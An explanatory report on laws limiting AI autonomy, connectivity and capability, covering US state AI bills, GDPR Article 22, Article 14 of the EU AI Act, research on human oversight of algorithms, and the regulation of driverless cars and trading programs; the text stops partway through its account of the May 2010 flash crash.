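# Laws limiting the autonomy, connectivity and capability of AI systems: what has been proposed, what has been enacted, and how well it has worked

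## What the laws try to limit, and how to tell whether they worked

Laws limiting AI systems restrict how far those systems may act without a person, what they may connect to, and how capable they may become. They range from a Nevada statute on cutting off utility service to proposed international treaties. Some are in force, many more are only proposals, and few have existed long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

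When a company wants to pay a supplier, a chatbot can draft the bank transfer by filling in the name, amount and reference. An employee then reads the draft, logs in to the bank and sends it. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, can also do the rest. It has the bank password, sends the money, and calls on other agents to check the invoice. The chatbot and the agent may run on the same model.

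### Autonomy, connectivity and capability

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Connectivity is the range of networks, accounts, tools, devices and other AI systems that it can reach and act on. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. The agent in this example has more autonomy and connectivity than the chatbot, but the two may be equally capable.

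Each property can change without changing the other two. If the company adds a setting that holds every payment until an employee approves it, the agent has less autonomy but the same connectivity and capability. If the company takes away the agent's bank password instead, the agent loses connectivity. It can still plan and act without approval, but it can't access the bank. Switching to a stronger model while keeping the same settings and password increases only capability.

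*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly holds the model, the tools and the computer constant. It gives the agent the same request each time (a question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and varies only the user's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, the designer chooses the agent's level of autonomy, which need not follow from how good the model is.

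Some frameworks tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, by Morris and colleagues, in which levels of autonomy rise with general capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what its owner allows. The owner can choose any level of autonomy up to a limit set by the agent's capability. The limit is the third level for data-analysis tools, which the framework likens to a junior operator, and the fourth for advanced coding agents.

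Connectivity is harder to keep apart from capability. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers can reach accounts that nobody gave it, so a limit on connections is only as strong as the barrier behind it. (Connectivity was the property at issue in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

A legislature that wants to limit autonomy, connectivity or capability needs something an inspector can measure. Benchmarks exist for capability, though they are imperfect. Autonomy has no standard scale, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which warns that without gradations, a law would hold an agent that runs a fixed sequence of steps to the same standard as one that acts independently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reviews possible measures. Some researchers grade an agent by how long its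 tasks would take a human, from minutes to months. Others grade it by the person's role: "in the loop", approving actions; "on the loop", watching and able to step in; or "off the loop" altogether. The paper itself tries to assess autonomy from the agent's code.

*Defining AI Agents* notes that most existing tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which do not measure how much user involvement an agent needs. A law based on benchmark scores would cover a highly capable system under close supervision but exempt a mediocre one that runs unsupervised.

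### The forms a legal limit can take

The bluntest limit is a ban, such as Nevada's AB 325, which forbids public utilities to let AI make the final decision on reducing or shutting off service in an emergency. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, lists it among dozens of state measures. The ban limits only autonomy. A utility may still use AI to recommend a shutoff, and the law doesn't restrict how capable that AI can be.

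A milder approach is to permit an activity on conditions. Another Nevada law, AB 406, lets mental health providers use AI only for administrative support and requires independent review of its output. Licences for driverless cars also work this way, making the activity lawful for anyone who meets the terms.

Other laws impose a duty only above a threshold, such as a set amount of computing power or revenue. California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a document explaining how it manages the risks of its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Smaller companies are exempt. The weakness of this approach is that the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes.

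A shutdown duty requires someone to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a system. The bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would create such a duty. The duty allows the system to keep running, so its value depends on whether the controls work when needed and whether anyone is willing to use them.

Criminal offences apply to people. New Hampshire's HB 143, for example, makes the owner or operator of an AI chat service criminally and civilly liable for knowingly directing communication to a child with intent to encourage, among other things, self-harm or violent crime. Requiring knowledge and intent suits cases where a person plans harm, but it works poorly when a system does harm that its developer never wanted, which is the case many AI safety proposals are written for.

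Treaties bind states, so a government that joins one must usually pass its own law before any company has to do anything. The parties also need verification, a means of checking that the others comply.

Legislatures can also change who is liable for the harm an AI system causes, without limiting the system's autonomy. California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

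### Drafts, bills and laws in force

People use the word "law" for texts with very different legal status. A draft that its sponsors have circulated but not introduced has the lowest. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have federal law override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

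A bill is a text that a legislator has formally introduced. It has no legal force even after both chambers pass it, because a governor or president can still veto it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) surveyed the state's AI bills in mid-September 2026, when Newsom had signed several on chatbots and audits and had not yet acted on the rest.

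A statute's duties can begin long after it becomes law, and it may be replaced in between, so both dates are worth checking. Colorado enacted a broad AI Act in 2024, built on risk management and a duty of care, and then delayed its starting date. A federal lawsuit followed, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, six weeks before the new starting date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notice and disclosure. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by an advocacy group for startups, gives January 2027 as the date the replacement takes effect, so neither of Colorado's general AI statutes is in force as of December 2026.

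In American usage, regulations are rules that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. New Mexico's HB 178, for example, directs the state's board of nursing to set a standard for AI in nursing rather than setting one itself. In the European Union, a regulation is closer to a statute: it is legislation that applies directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act is a regulation in this sense. An American executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court but did not repeal any of them.

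A treaty that states have signed may not yet bind them. A state signs, later ratifies, and is bound once the treaty enters into force, which may require a set number of ratifications or ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

Voluntary codes are promises that companies make and can usually withdraw, but they can gain legal weight indirectly. For example, SB 53 requires a developer to describe publicly how it takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, even when following them is voluntary.

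### How few proposals become law

Nearly every American state whose legislature met in 2026 introduced AI bills, according to a technology trade association's release, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). Engine put the number of bills at more than 1,500. By July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Babwah Brennen (2026) of New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

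Dividing 109 by 1,500 would not give a reliable success rate, because the two figures come from different lists that define an AI bill differently. Both numbers need to come from the same source. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives both for 2024 and 2025, using a broad definition that includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* gives both for 2025 alone, using a narrower definition that covers bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI.

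| Period | Counted by | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MultiState | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| 2025, private-sector AI | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 (includes bills passed but not yet signed) | 9.5% |
| 2025 | Babwah Brennen | no count | 159 | |
| 2026, to July 1 | Babwah Brennen | no count | 109 | |
| 2026 sessions | Engine | more than 1,500 | no count | |

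AI bills do not fail unusually often. On average, fewer than 15% of all state bills become law, according to MultiState. FiscalNote's *2026 states session recap report* found that the rate for bills on all subjects ranged from 1.1% in Minnesota to nearly 70% in Colorado.

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts 144 laws for the year instead of 145, classifies 67 as dealing with deepfakes, 22 as binding only public bodies, and 27 as imposing no duty on anyone. The remaining 28, about one for every 43 bills introduced, impose specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI.

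Laws aimed at the most capable models are rarer still, and by October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. None of the three states' laws limits how capable a model may be.

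### Four tests of success

Evaluating a rule that is in force means answering four questions: did the people it applies to comply, did they change their behaviour as a result, did the harm it was meant to prevent decrease, and would the change have happened anyway (the counterfactual test)?

Good results on one of these measures can be no evidence of good results on the next. If every large developer in California publishes a safety framework, they have all complied with that part of SB 53. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such documents before the state required them, so compliance may have taken little more than some redrafting. The law's effect on harm is just as hard to judge, because the law is concerned with catastrophes that have not occurred. Having none before or after the law would be consistent with the law working or having no effect.

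The counterfactual test is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. In an invented example, a country orders its banks to have a person approve every payment that an AI agent sends. Mistaken and fraudulent payments fall from 1,000 in the year before the rule to 600 in the year after, and the finance minister claims that the rule prevented 400. In a neighbouring country with the same agents but no such rule, the count falls from 1,000 to 700 because the software got better. If both counts would have changed by the same amount without the rule, the rule prevented about 100 bad payments. If the use of agents had instead grown so fast that the neighbour's count doubled to 2,000 while the first country's rose to 1,400, the rule would have prevented about 600 by the same comparison, even though bad payments rose by 40%.

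The comparison depends on finding a similar state that the law did not affect, which is hard for advanced AI. A handful of companies sell the same models in many places, so a rule in one state may change the product in all of them. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law on roughly those grounds, calling it a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the standard for the rest. If that is right, comparing Illinois with a state without the law would show no difference, however much the law had achieved. Timing also complicates the comparison, because businesses can respond to a law before it takes effect. Any business that rebuilt its systems to meet Colorado's 2024 act was responding to a law that never took effect.

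The federal campaign against state AI laws is a real example of the same problem. Trump's December 2025 order also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen thinks the federal pressure may have contributed to the drop. Part of the drop is due to Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota holding regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

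If the threat to funding had worked, the states with the most to lose should have been less likely to pass AI laws. Whether they were depends on how California is counted. Babwah Brennen found that states that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband money, compared with $921 million for those that had not. California was in the second group but was expected to legislate later in the year. Moving it to the first group changed the averages to $874 million and $780 million, reversing the pattern. California has since enacted several AI laws.

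## Rules that a human must oversee automated decisions

European data protection law limited decisions made by machines alone long before anyone drafted a bill about AI agents. France restricted some automated decisions in a 1978 statute, and a European directive extended the idea to other countries in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has been the governing rule since May 2018. It is an early example of human oversight, a legal requirement that a person be able to understand, override or stop an automated system.

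### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines. It applies only when there is a decision about a person, but the GDPR does not define "decision".

The decision must also rest "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The article covers a bank whose computer rejects loan applications without any employee's involvement, but not one whose employees study each file and make up their own minds. It is less clear whether the article applies when an employee clicks "confirm" on everything. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that, read literally, such laws let an organisation avoid the restrictions by adding even nominal human involvement. European data protection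 authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

Finally, the decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example. Recommending a film would rarely qualify.

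Even then, an organisation may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

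The right to human intervention applies after a decision has been made. Green objects that people who have already been harmed must then ask for a review themselves, and many of them will not know that they can.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

A German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, according to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If that was right, both companies could have avoided Article 22, SCHUFA because it made no decision and the bank because an employee was involved.

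The EU's Court of Justice closed that gap on December 7, 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, in the wording quoted by Michalsons, another law firm. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

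The judgment does not define "draws strongly". In this case, the bank refused almost all applicants with a low score. A lender that treats the score as one of ten factors might not be drawing strongly on it. The reasoning could also apply to AI agents. If an agent ranks 2,000 job applicants and a manager interviews only the top five, the ranking is arguably an automated decision to reject the other 1,995.

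### Attempts to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

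The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop these changes in its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and any line of the text can still change until the institutions agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). As of December 2026, the amendments have not changed Article 22.

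### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to build "high-risk" systems so that a person can control them. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. AI can also be high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It exempts purely military systems, so it does not set rules for human control of weapons.

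Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article also lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows how each duty would apply to an invented agent that screens job applicants.

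| The overseer must be able to | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it sometimes misreads foreign qualifications, and see when it does |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Treat the ranking as something to check |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability, a rank or a share of criteria met |
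| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Stop it without leaving applicants with contradictory letters |

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Another article requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

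Under these rules, the overseer must be able to override the system but decides how often to do so, and no one has to approve each output.

These duties do not yet bind anyone. Those for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that enforce the Act and assess systems.

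| Systems | Date on which Article 14 starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by August 2, 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant design change |

The last row matters most for companies because a hiring tool that goes on the market in November 2027 can remain exempt from Article 14 for as long as its design does not change significantly.

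The same regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that bodies assessing high-risk systems can apply to cover. The high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A simple program that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk, but a general office agent does not become so by taking thousands of steps without supervision.

Where Article 14 covers an agent, the stop button requirement suits it least of all the article's duties. A program that produces one score is simple to stop, but an agent may already have sent half of a batch of emails, changed a database and handed work to other agents. Stopping it safely requires a record of what it has done and a way to undo it.

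### Whether people can do the job

The argument for human oversight holds only if the overseer notices errors, has time to deal with them, has the authority to overrule the machine and is willing to use that authority.

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They included 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their central principle: 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised the official's discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. He then compared what the policies ask of people with published research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably do any of what the policies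 ask.

His sample came from searches, news stories and academic literature, so it does not show how common each type of rule is worldwide. It also predates today's agents, and most of the research concerns people looking at a single prediction or alert.

**Noticing errors.** Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its output less. It leads people to miss problems the system does not flag, and to follow its advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), one of the experiments Green cites. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments.

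The problem extends beyond students. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate, according to research that Green reviews. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Both findings undermine the first three rows of the Article 14 table, which are based on the assumption that informed overseers do a better job.

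Human reviewers need enough time to check what a system does. If an agent takes 3,000 actions in a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take ten minutes, but other software usually has to identify those 30 actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions to watching the agent. Whether they interrupted at the right moments is unknown. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. Users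 may be inattentive, or most of the requests may be harmless. A study would have to include requests known to be harmful to distinguish between these explanations.

**Having authority** is the easiest condition for a law to meet, and in many high-stakes settings officials already have it. American judges, for example, do not have to follow risk scores. But authority to decide a case does not give an official control over the system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that oversight rules encourage such blame by making the person nearest the error responsible for a tool that someone else chose.

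People who oversee automated decisions vary widely in how willing they are to overrule them. When Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, job centre clerks changed the category it assigned in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite automated recommendations to release them. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

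The American data also show that human review reduces errors only if overrides are right more often than they are wrong. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 15 of the errors but also reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, or 19, so total errors rise from 50 to 54. If the reviewer reversed only 1% of the correct decisions, total errors would fall to about 45. Under a law that counts overrides as proof of meaningful oversight, the first reviewer would rate higher than the second despite adding errors.

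Some overseers do help. An evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green acknowledges this result but treats it as an exception.

### Can the rule be repaired?

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these failures come from bad design. A reviewer who sees the computer's answer first tends to stay close to it, so designers could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the recommendation. Experiments have found that this improves the decisions reviewers and computers make together. Other designs give the reviewer relevant information but no recommendation. Still others require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, which might deter careless overrides but also makes it easier to accept the computer's answer than to reject it.

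Green expects better design to help somewhat but doubts that it can be enough. Green argues that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask the same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. But a reviewer who is worse than the algorithm overall can still catch particular errors, especially with information the algorithm lacks, such as that a file belongs to a different person. Whether a given reviewer does so has to be tested.

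Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm. It would run these tests first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would then keep tracking when officials override the algorithm, for example to check for racial disparities.

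Green's proposal would not always increase human involvement. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. The proposal is also designed for government, and a private employer has no elected body to review its hiring software.

None of the policies Green reviewed required anyone to test the person and the algorithm together before use. For an agent, testers could plant known errors among its actions and count how many the overseer stops before they take effect. Such a test could fit under Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. The technical standards, whose lateness helped to delay the article, will partly determine how much evidence of effective oversight is needed.

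## Driverless cars and trading programs: autonomy allowed on conditions

Nobody can approve each turn of a driverless car's wheel or each order a high-speed trading program sends, so laws let both act alone under certain conditions. These conditions cover who may run the system, where, within what limits, and what must happen when something goes wrong. Both industries count their failures, in crashes per million miles or in money lost, which makes it possible to check how well the conditions have worked.

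### How treaty law stopped requiring a driver

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that covers most of Europe, reads: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." That driver must be able to control the vehicle at all times. Read literally, the article rules out a car that drives itself. (The United States is not a party to the convention.)

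Governments relaxed the 1968 treaty's driver requirement in two steps. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed systems that steer or brake if they met UN vehicle rules or if the driver could override them or switch them off, but the car still needed a driver. Article 34 bis removed that need. It has been in force since July 14, 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, in the Dutch government's treaty database. The British foreign ministry published the article's text as FCDO's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). The 1968 requirement stays in the treaty, but an automated driving system now satisfies it by complying with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This exception applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so German approval does not allow a driverless car on French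 roads.

### UN Regulation 157 and its successor

The treaty leaves the practical limits to technical rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant supervision. It originally allowed them only at speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams, and only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions. The driver must be belted into the driver's seat and ready to take over, and the car must carry a "black box", according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*.

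When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds and then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h.

Germany proposed the higher speed in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. Experts from China, France, the UK and several other countries were "rather supportive", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the 130 km/h limit in June 2022, together with rules on changing lanes and responding to emergency vehicles. The new limit took effect in January 2023, almost exactly two years after the original.

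Regulation 157 still requires a driver who can take over. In June 2026 the same forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, expected to become number 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk, rather than setting a top speed. A safety case is harder to check than a speed limit because judging it takes expertise and access to the manufacturer's data. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than a validation of the technology.

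The regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the text on July 28, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. The forum also approved a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Germany: a supervisor who does not watch the road

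Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving has allowed driverless cars in regular traffic since July 2021. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area in which it may operate. The vehicle's keeper must provide "technical supervision", meaning a named person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre.

The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car stops and proposes crossing it, and the supervisor accepts or rejects the proposal. If the radio link fails, the car must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which the act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. The car must also store data on such events for the authority.

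This arrangement avoids some of the problems Green found with human oversight of government algorithms, because the supervisor answers specific questions and does not have to spot rare errors among many correct decisions. But the supervisor learns only of problems the car has detected, so a car that mistook a closed lane for an open one would not alert the supervisor.

### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

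California has licensed self-driving cars in stages. It allowed tests with a safety driver from 2014 and tests without one from 2018. A company needs a separate "deployment" permit before it can charge passengers. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applied these powers to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

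In August 2023 another state agency let Cruise sell rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's rules allowed only two penalties, suspending a permit or revoking it. Instead of using either, the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her 20 feet underneath it. Engineers hired for Cruise's inquiry concluded that the car dragged her because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and started a fallback manoeuvre, pulling over to reach a safe stopping place.

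The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, which included that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the Assembly's account, Cruise was accused of pausing the crash video before it showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report.

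Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the same cars running the same software remained legal as long as a safety driver was on board. The suspension limited the cars' autonomy but not their capability. It had no end date, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a safety driver. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

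The permit system got particular vehicles off the road within a day, but it was less effective for finding out what they were doing. The DMV depended on the company's video of the crash, and it learned about cars stranded in traffic only from social media and the news. New rules from April 2026 require companies to report every stranded car, as well as system failures and miles driven. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules also require 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and they let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending the permit.

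In November 2026 the DMV used its permit powers to restrict Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways in the spring and recalled about 4,000 vehicles, after 13 incidents in which its cars entered closed construction zones. It began returning to freeways in late July with changes meant to fix the problem. On November 5 three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone, south of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, but the DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways from November 11.

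The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority.

### What the crash figures show

The most useful independent comparison of robotaxis with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To make the data more comparable, the researchers read the account of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents they kept met that standard, even counting the doubtful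 ones.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo publishes its own comparison over a longer distance, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that uses insurance claims instead of police reports.

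| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Human drivers in the same urban areas, freeways excluded | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Human drivers on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |
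| Insurance claims study | 25.3 million | Human drivers in general | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |

Three different methods all show a benefit, so differences in how people report crashes are unlikely to explain all of it. The size of the benefit is less certain. About half the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury severity between automated and human-driven vehicles. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles counted were driven by versions that no longer exist.

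All the rates are for one company, because the others publish few or no mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable crashes by driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate from them. Jang avoids the need for mileage figures by comparing types of crash across all companies' automated vehicles. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one car turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of these vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares do not measure how often the automated vehicles crash.

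Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, and Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so neither study shows whether the DMV was right to restrict Waymo's freeway driving.

The figures also don't show that California's permits made the cars safer. Arizona lets companies start after filing some paperwork, without a series of permits, and Waymo's crash rate was if anything lower in Phoenix (1.1 per million miles) than in San Francisco (1.56). This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the streets differ and a company that has to satisfy California can use the same software in Arizona. California's test miles alone can't prove much either. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, a driver would have 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a better than one-in-three chance of driving that distance without a crash. The permit depends much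 more on the safety case and on what the DMV does after the cars are on the road.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

Trading programs fail faster than cars, and one program's trades can trigger another's. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The two US regulators for securities and futures, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

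High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. All this trading counted as volume, so the seller's program, as designed, sold faster while the market was falling. If volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if nobody new wants to buy.

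At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds, which helped the price steady and then recover. In individual shares, separate stops at many trading firms made the fall worse. These firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, and as the firms withdrew, hardly any buyers were left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

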